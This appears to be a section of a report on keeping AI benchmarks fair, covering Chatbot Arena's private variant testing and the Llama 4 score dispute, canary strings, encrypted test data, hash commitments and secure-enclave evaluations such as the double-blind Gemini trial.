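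Epoch could also publish the 12 problems it removed and explain what was wrong with each. This would not affect current scores, and it would let outsiders judge whether the errors were as clear as Epoch believes. Epoch would probably need OpenAI's permission to publish at least some of them. Readers also have to trust that the other 135 changes were genuine corrections, although an organiser can use cryptographic methods to prove which version of a hidden test it used.

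*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved as of August 2026. Because nobody had the solutions, Epoch doesn't need to hide them, and no company can have bought them in advance. An AI system has to prove or disprove each problem within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A Lean statement can differ from the problem it is meant to express, but any mathematician who knows Lean can check whether it does.

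## Chatbot Arena: private testing before a public score

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, write a new question for each comparison, so there are no stored questions for a company to buy or steal. But companies can test unreleased models there in private, and the site publishes scores only for the models they later release. In early 2025, researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch.

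### How votes become ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Researchers from several universities launched the site in May 2023, and its operators have since renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Visitors had made more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

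A simple win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. If one model's score is *D* points higher than another's, it should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins against it 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time. After *n* votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a model's score is about 347/√*n*, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

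Chatbot Arena scores can be manipulated even though there is no fixed test. The operators decide how often each model appears, who receives the conversations, when to retire a model and which scores to publish.

### Finding the private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study after they noticed that one of Cohere's models appeared unusually rarely, then learned from the operators that some companies were testing several variants in private.

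The published records leave out private tests, so the researchers ran a program that entered 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025. The program asked each model who made it, asked a trivial question, and then voted for a tie. The site discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the program did not affect the ranking.

Many of the models had codenames that were not on the leaderboard. When asked who made them, 27 named Meta, 10 Google and 7 Amazon. The site's separate ranking for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because chatbots can be wrong about who made them, but the operators did not dispute them in their reply. In a statement quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the operators confirmed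 that they had helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4.

In its reply, Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January. But some of Cohere's tests were part of the study. Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear and that smaller laboratories may not have known they could ask to test more than one.

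The operators also stressed that they publish the score of the released model, not the highest score from testing. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since a company can test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. In that case, the released model's score is also the highest score from testing.

### What a company gains from 27 tries

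Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with different true scores and found that the best of 20 would score about 50 points above the family's average. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives a larger gain, about 100 points from ten variants. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of true scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

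The objection is fair, because the gain depends heavily on how much the variants differ in quality. If they are all equally good, their scores differ only by chance. The highest of 27 scores will then be 2.0 standard errors too high on average, by the best-of-*k* calculation from the ImageNet case, or 13 points after 3,000 votes per variant. For 50 variants, the same calculation gives 14 points, a little more than Arena's estimate.

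Real differences between the variants increase the gain and change its makeup. The table assumes 27 variants with 3,000 votes each and normally distributed true scores.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Winner's score above the family average | Real difference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

Arena is therefore right that a large gain must come mostly from a variant that voters really prefer. Only the last column is an error in the winner's score, though Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias. The rest of the gain is still unfair to a rival that submits one model without knowing that it could test more. It also reflects the preferences of this site's visitors, who may not want the same things as other users.

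Picking the best score from several variants benefits less from luck when the variants are similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that the best of 27 related variants has to clear the same statistical threshold as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. Similarity probably reduces luck less on Chatbot Arena than on a fixed test, because each variant gets different questions from different people, which makes more of the noise independent.

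Arena also replied that the effect of luck quickly disappears as new votes come in. New votes do dilute it, but not very fast. If a model enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and a score that is 13 points too high, its combined score would still be about 8 points too high after another 2,000 votes. The site could remove the error by leaving out the votes from before the release.

The researchers also tested the effect on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, and the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a company allowed to keep the higher score can still gain several places by luck alone.

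Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference. But the paper describes these scores as the extremes, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

### Votes and conversations as training data

A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, so running more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

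Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose weights are public but whose licences restrict their use, received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, and accused the study of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. But the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the share that went to open models. Arena's figure is also no answer to the complaint that two companies received almost 40% of the data.

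Part of the reason is that some models appear more often. One Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in 34% of the sampled comparisons on their busiest days. The highest share for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Each figure is a maximum from a sample of 100 to 152 comparisons, so luck probably inflates the largest ones. Arena explained that it shows the best models more often to improve the site for its visitors. That is a reasonable aim, but the practice also gives the leading companies more data.

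The data are useful because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version trained without Arena conversations won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7%, and the 70% version won 49.9%.

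Arena correctly objected that the result does not show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge. Model rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on the live site, but the match may be weaker for models trained on data from the site. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena data helps with this kind of prompt, since the standard error of each win rate is about two percentage points, far too small to explain the improvement. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 65.9% with the most Arena data, so the training did not make the model better at everything.

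### Models that quietly stop appearing

The operators' software listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, averaging ten or fewer comparisons in March and April 2025. Official and unannounced removals together affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of models with private weights.

An inactive model keeps a score based on old questions, even as visitors' questions change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, but a retired model that was good at Russian would not gain from that increase. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. The researchers chose win rates that differed sharply between the tasks, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how much it has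 distorted the real ranking. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them.

### Llama 4: the listed model and the released one

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, in an announcement quoted by Willison. The score put this version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that the version people could download was different. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after Chatbot Arena's operators added it, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

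The rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's leaderboard name. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators nevertheless said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to update their rules.

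New votes could not have corrected this score, because voters did like the experimental model. The ranking misled readers because it was for a model they could not get.

### The rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company can have a model's score listed up to two weeks before full release if it opens the model to Arena's visitors and publicly commits to releasing it. The company must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Listed models must stay available for at least 30 days.

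Companies can still test models privately, and the policy now explicitly allows them to test several variants, limited only by the site's capacity. Each variant stays on the site until it has enough votes for a stable score (at least 1,000) or the company withdraws it. Arena gives the results only to the company, along with conversation data to help it improve its models. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80%.

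The rules for public models are much stricter. Once Arena begins testing one, the company cannot stop the test, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps both sets of rules.

After the 2025 study, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its 2026 policy, Arena applies a similar label, "preliminary", to any model first tested anonymously. This covers more models, but Arena requires only "enough" new votes and does not say in the policy whether the old ones still count afterwards. Arena can exclude old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which gives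 no reason.

Readers still cannot find out how many variants a company tested. The changelog's entries from April to October 2026 list new models and changes in method, but no private tests. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published two years after the site's launch, reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models, but did not break the tests down by company. Arena releases its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work, but they cannot count the private tests from these.

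Arena also has a commercial reason to keep its customers' results confidential. Constantin reports that Arena's paid evaluation service, which sells detailed analysis to AI companies and other businesses, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Some companies on the leaderboard are therefore likely to be paying customers, and they would probably not welcome a rule that exposed their weaker models.

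### Limiting tests or publishing them

Singh and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

Limiting how many variants a company can test privately reduces how much it can gain by publishing only the best score. With three equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, the best score would be about 5 points too high, compared with 13 points for 27 variants. A limit also reduces how much data the company can collect and how often it can adjust a model in response to votes. But a limit of three variants at a time would still allow 27 in nine rounds, and if the scores stayed private, readers would not know how many variants the company had tested.

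Publishing every score lets readers compare the winner with the rest. If Meta's 27 variants had all scored within a few points of each other, readers could conclude that luck had probably decided which came first. If one had scored 40 points above the rest, they could be fairly confident that voters preferred it. But publication would not stop a company from using each test to train a better-adapted model for the next one. AH2AC2, the Hanabi challenge, limits each registered team to one run as well as publishing the result automatically.

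Yang and Chen suggest a smaller step, in which a leaderboard asks each company for the number of candidates it tested and a record of how it chose them before seeing any results. Readers could then estimate the effect of luck without seeing the losing scores. But a company could understate how many private tests it had run elsewhere, and the estimate would not cover variants it developed in response to earlier scores. Arena already knows how many tests were run on its own site, so it would not have to rely on companies' word for those. It could publish the number when a model is released, and add the scores under codenames to avoid revealing what the unreleased models were.

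## Encrypted test files and sealed computation

The ARC Prize and Epoch both send hidden questions to the companies whose models they test, and rely on those companies to keep their promises about the data. Technical methods can replace some of that trust. The simplest help honest developers avoid training on a test by accident, while the most elaborate let an organiser test a company's model without showing the company the questions.

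### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique run of characters that an organiser puts in every file of a test. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own, so that developers who filtered for it would remove those benchmarks too.

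The method depends on benchmark designers adding a string and developers filtering for it. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that MATH, MMLU and two other widely used benchmarks have no such string. BIG-bench has one, but Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) mention in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* that OpenAI still found the benchmark too compromised to use.

Several later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce the BIG-bench string. This doesn't prove that they trained on the tasks, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. Google looks for the benchmark questions themselves instead of the string. The LessWrong post calls this a weaker filter, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, since it also catches questions copied without the string. The two filters catch different documents,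 and the commenter would prefer to use both.

An organiser can also use a canary string to detect a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, attaches a 28-character string to every item in its unpublished part and searches the output of submitted agents for it. The search allows for small errors; one wrong character still gives a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or 96%. However, the first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model could guess those and reach 79% without having seen the string, so only a much closer match is evidence of a leak.

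The same string also appears in AgentFairBench's public files, so a model that reproduces it may have learned it from those files rather than from leaked private items. Outsiders can rarely establish that a developer never collected the public files. A second string, used only on the private items, would remove the ambiguity.

### Encrypted files with a published key

Jacovi and colleagues recommend that researchers encrypt test data before publishing it and publish the key next to the file. A password-protected zip archive is enough. The programs that collect training text from the web gather what they can read, and some of them unpack ordinary compressed files automatically, so the archive needs a password, even a public one.

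The researchers also recommend a licence with a "no derivatives" clause, which lets people share the encrypted file but not an altered version, such as a decrypted copy. They ask websites that host datasets not to display test data in their online viewers, and they ask other researchers not to print test examples in their papers.

Publishing an encrypted file with its key protects it only from accidental collection, because any person or program can use the key to decrypt it. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume that everyone involved wants clean test data. They think contamination comes mainly from a lack of resources and conflicting business interests, not from sabotage. They also note that researchers often bypass leaderboards with hidden answers. Across five datasets with such leaderboards, they found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose researchers cited the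 dataset but never submitted to its leaderboard, reporting scores on the public development data instead.

Encryption also can't protect answers that were online before the test existed. If a model has to guess the star rating of a product review, for instance, it may have been trained on the original page, which shows the rating. Jacovi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the source page of each item and to discard items whose source reveals the answer.

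### Fingerprints that fix a test in advance

Entrants in a contest with a hidden test must trust that the organiser won't change the questions or answers after seeing the entries. The organiser can rule out such changes with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code that serves as its fingerprint.

Suppose a test has three multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the correct answers are a, b and c. The organiser runs the text "abc" through SHA-256, a standard hash function, and gets a 64-character code that begins with ba7816bf and ends with f20015ad. The organiser publishes the code before the contest and the answers afterwards. Anyone can then run "abc" through the same function and check that the result matches the published code. If the organiser had switched the last answer to d, the code would be completely different, and nobody knows a practical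 way to find a second text that produces the same code.

In this small example, the fingerprint would reveal the answers, because there are only 4³ = 64 possible answer keys and an entrant could quickly compute the code for each one and see which matches. The organiser can prevent this by adding a long random string to the answers before computing the code, then publishing that string with the test at the end. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. CAR-bench applies hashing to the entrants' software instead, identifying each submission by a code computed from its contents.

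A commitment proves only that the file has not changed. The test may still be bad, or the organiser may have shown it to a friend. An organiser could also publish several fingerprints and later reveal whichever test gave the most convenient result, so entrants should insist on one fingerprint per contest.

*TRUCE*, a paper by Rajore and colleagues that describes several ways to run private benchmarks, suggests a separate commitment for each question. This suits a test that the organiser never intends to publish. If Epoch had published a separate commitment for each FrontierMath problem, for instance, outsiders could have confirmed how many problems it changed in 2026 without reading any of them.

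Separate commitments also let an outside auditor check the quality of the questions. The auditor picks some at random, and the organiser reveals only those. Because the organiser has already committed to every question, it cannot swap in better ones. If fewer than 95% of the questions are sound, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones all pass is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%.

Much smaller audits can find serious problems. Epoch ended up correcting or removing 42% of FrontierMath, so a random sample of ten problems would have had only about a 0.4% chance (0.58¹⁰) of containing no faulty ones. This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. Epoch originally estimated that only 7% of the problems were faulty, which suggests that errors in research mathematics are hard to recognise.

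### Running the test inside an enclave

An organiser can keep its test questions secret from a company, and the company's model can stay secret from the organiser, if both send their material to a computer that neither can look inside. Chip makers sell processors that provide this kind of protected environment, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown, so even the owner of the computer cannot read the data.

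Rajore and colleagues built a platform that supports such tests, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, worked out a protocol in more detail. Leaving out some of the cryptography, it works like this:

1. The organiser and the company agree on the software that will run the test, and one of them starts an enclave with it. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting.
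2. The chip signs a report containing fingerprints of the software and the enclave's encryption key. This step is called attestation.
3. Both sides check the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on.
4. The company encrypts its model and the organiser encrypts its test, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test.
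6. The enclave releases the score, along with a second signed report that ties the score to fingerprints of the model and the test. The two sides publish this report in a public log.

Step 3 protects the secrets only if both sides understand the software, because a program running in an enclave could still copy the questions and send them out. The safest arrangement is open-source software that always compiles to the same file, so anyone can rebuild it and compute the expected fingerprint.

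But companies don't want to publish all the code that runs their models. Trask and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company blacks out the secret parts, and a checking tool confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network. The organiser then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, even without knowing what the code does.

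Schnabl and colleagues add a later stage in which the company runs its model for customers inside an enclave. The enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the one in the log and runs the model only if they match, so customers could confirm that they were using the model that earned the score. Arena relies instead on a written confirmation from the company.

### Measured costs

Rajore and colleagues timed four small public models on an Nvidia H100, an AI processor, with and without its protected mode. They also tested EzPC, a cryptographic method that needs no special hardware. The table gives the time per test item and the amount of data EzPC sent between the two parties' machines.

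| Model | Ordinary H100 | Protected H100 | EzPC | EzPC data per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.33 s | 0.3 GB |
| BERT-base (text) | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.32 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata (Hindi text) | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s | 12.2 s | 15 GB |
| Llama-2-7B (text) | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.3 s | 39 GB |

Protected mode slowed the largest model by about 1%. It slowed BERT-base by 18%, or a quarter of a millisecond. The timings come from ten items per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the added time was clearly small.

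Schnabl and colleagues got a far worse result because their enclaves, rented from Amazon, had no graphics processor. They ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to fit into the available memory. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. At that speed, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with eight minutes and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure is for an ordinary CPU without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

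The compression also affected the scores. The model in the enclave answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on ordinary CPUs, so the enclave probably didn't cause the drop. A company would still have good reason to object to a public score for a compressed version of its model. Protected graphics processors avoid the problem for any model small enough to fit on one.

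### Secrecy without trusted hardware

EzPC belongs to a family of methods called secure multi-party computation. In a simplified version, the organiser splits every number in a question into two random-looking parts, for example 7 into 1,203 and −1,196. It keeps one part and gives the other to the company. The company does the same with the numbers in its model. Neither side can learn anything from the parts it receives. To add two hidden numbers, each side adds the parts it holds. To multiply them, the two sides must exchange more random-looking messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token.

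With EzPC, the full Llama-2-7B test of 5,153 items would take 17.6 hours instead of under five minutes, and the two machines would exchange about 199,000 GB. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable, and it is for a small model that reads a short passage and gives a brief answer. But current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each new token requires another pass through the model. FrontierMath allows up to a million tokens per problem, and generating that many would take more than 11 days even at one second per token.

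EzPC requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret, and its fastest versions rely on both sides to run the agreed program faithfully.

Zero-knowledge proofs, another cryptographic option, let someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. A company could use one to prove that a particular model earned a particular score. But whoever produces the proof ordinarily needs both the model and the test, so this would not hide the questions from the company. Schnabl and colleagues also describe a system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower.

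### Trials with real organisations

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between an AI company and a government evaluator, in which the nonprofit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. The trial replaced both sides' secrets with public material, using the old model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

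Tests with real confidential questions followed in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had begun such tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's commercial models. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, ran one test with questions meant to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. These questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test, with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

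The model's replies left the enclave in encrypted form, and AVERI's staff decrypted them and graded them themselves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the replies. An evaluator who needs human graders can therefore use an enclave, but the model's owner has to accept that the evaluator will read everything the model writes.

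The trial shows that a large company will load a commercial model into an enclave for an outside test. It provides less evidence about computing overhead, because the technical report by Trask and colleagues cites Nvidia's figure of less than 5% rather than a measurement from the trial. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing. An organisation like the ARC Prize, which tests new models every few weeks, would have to repeat some of that work whenever a company changed its software.

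It also leaves open whether the method works for the largest models, since Flash-Lite is small and ran on a single H100. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) judged that the technique needed significant efficiency improvements before it would be viable for frontier models. Those models run on many processors at once, and OpenMined's earlier trial report warns that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model.

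In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement lists national security among the reasons a model or a test may have to stay secret.

### Who still has to be trusted

Users of an enclave have to trust the company that made the chip. If the secret numbers built into the chips leaked, an attacker could forge attestation reports. Nobody outside the chip maker can inspect the lowest layers of its software. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks that bypassed the protection of earlier enclaves.

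The two sides could run the same test on chips from two manufacturers, which would lower the risk of a false score but raise the risk of a leak. Suppose each type of chip has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. A false score would go undetected only if both types were flawed, so that risk falls to 0.25%. But the questions and the model would be on both machines, and a flaw in either could expose them, so the risk of a leak rises to almost 10%.

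Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave's secrets are safe unless the chip maker and the cloud provider work together. That is less reassuring in the Gemini trial, because the cloud provider was Google, the company that was not supposed to see the questions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation reports, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. Google could not rewrite all of its model software to use only functions on an approved list, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against that list.

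Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and plan to return to it. For now, Google's assurance that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" depends partly on trust in Google. The trial still protected much better against accidental leaks than an ordinary test through Google's public service, which might have logged the questions. A neutral cloud provider would strengthen the guarantee, but Google would then have to send its model to another company's machines.

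An enclave also cannot make a company take part. On Rajore and colleagues' platform, the owners of the model and the test must both agree to every run, whereas an organiser that uses a company's public service can test a model without asking the company. A company could therefore refuse sealed tests for any model it doesn't expect to do well.

Even a willing company may load a system into the enclave that differs from its product. A commercial AI system usually includes safety filters, search and software for managing long tasks, and these may not fit inside the enclave. The gap between scores from the ARC Prize's two harnesses shows how much such software can change a result.

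An enclave hides the questions but not the scores, so a company that gets many scores on the same test can still use them to tune its model. The organiser therefore still needs to limit the number of runs, and is well placed to do so because no run can start until the organiser loads the test. If the agreed software also published every result in the public log, readers could see how many versions a company had tried before it announced a score.
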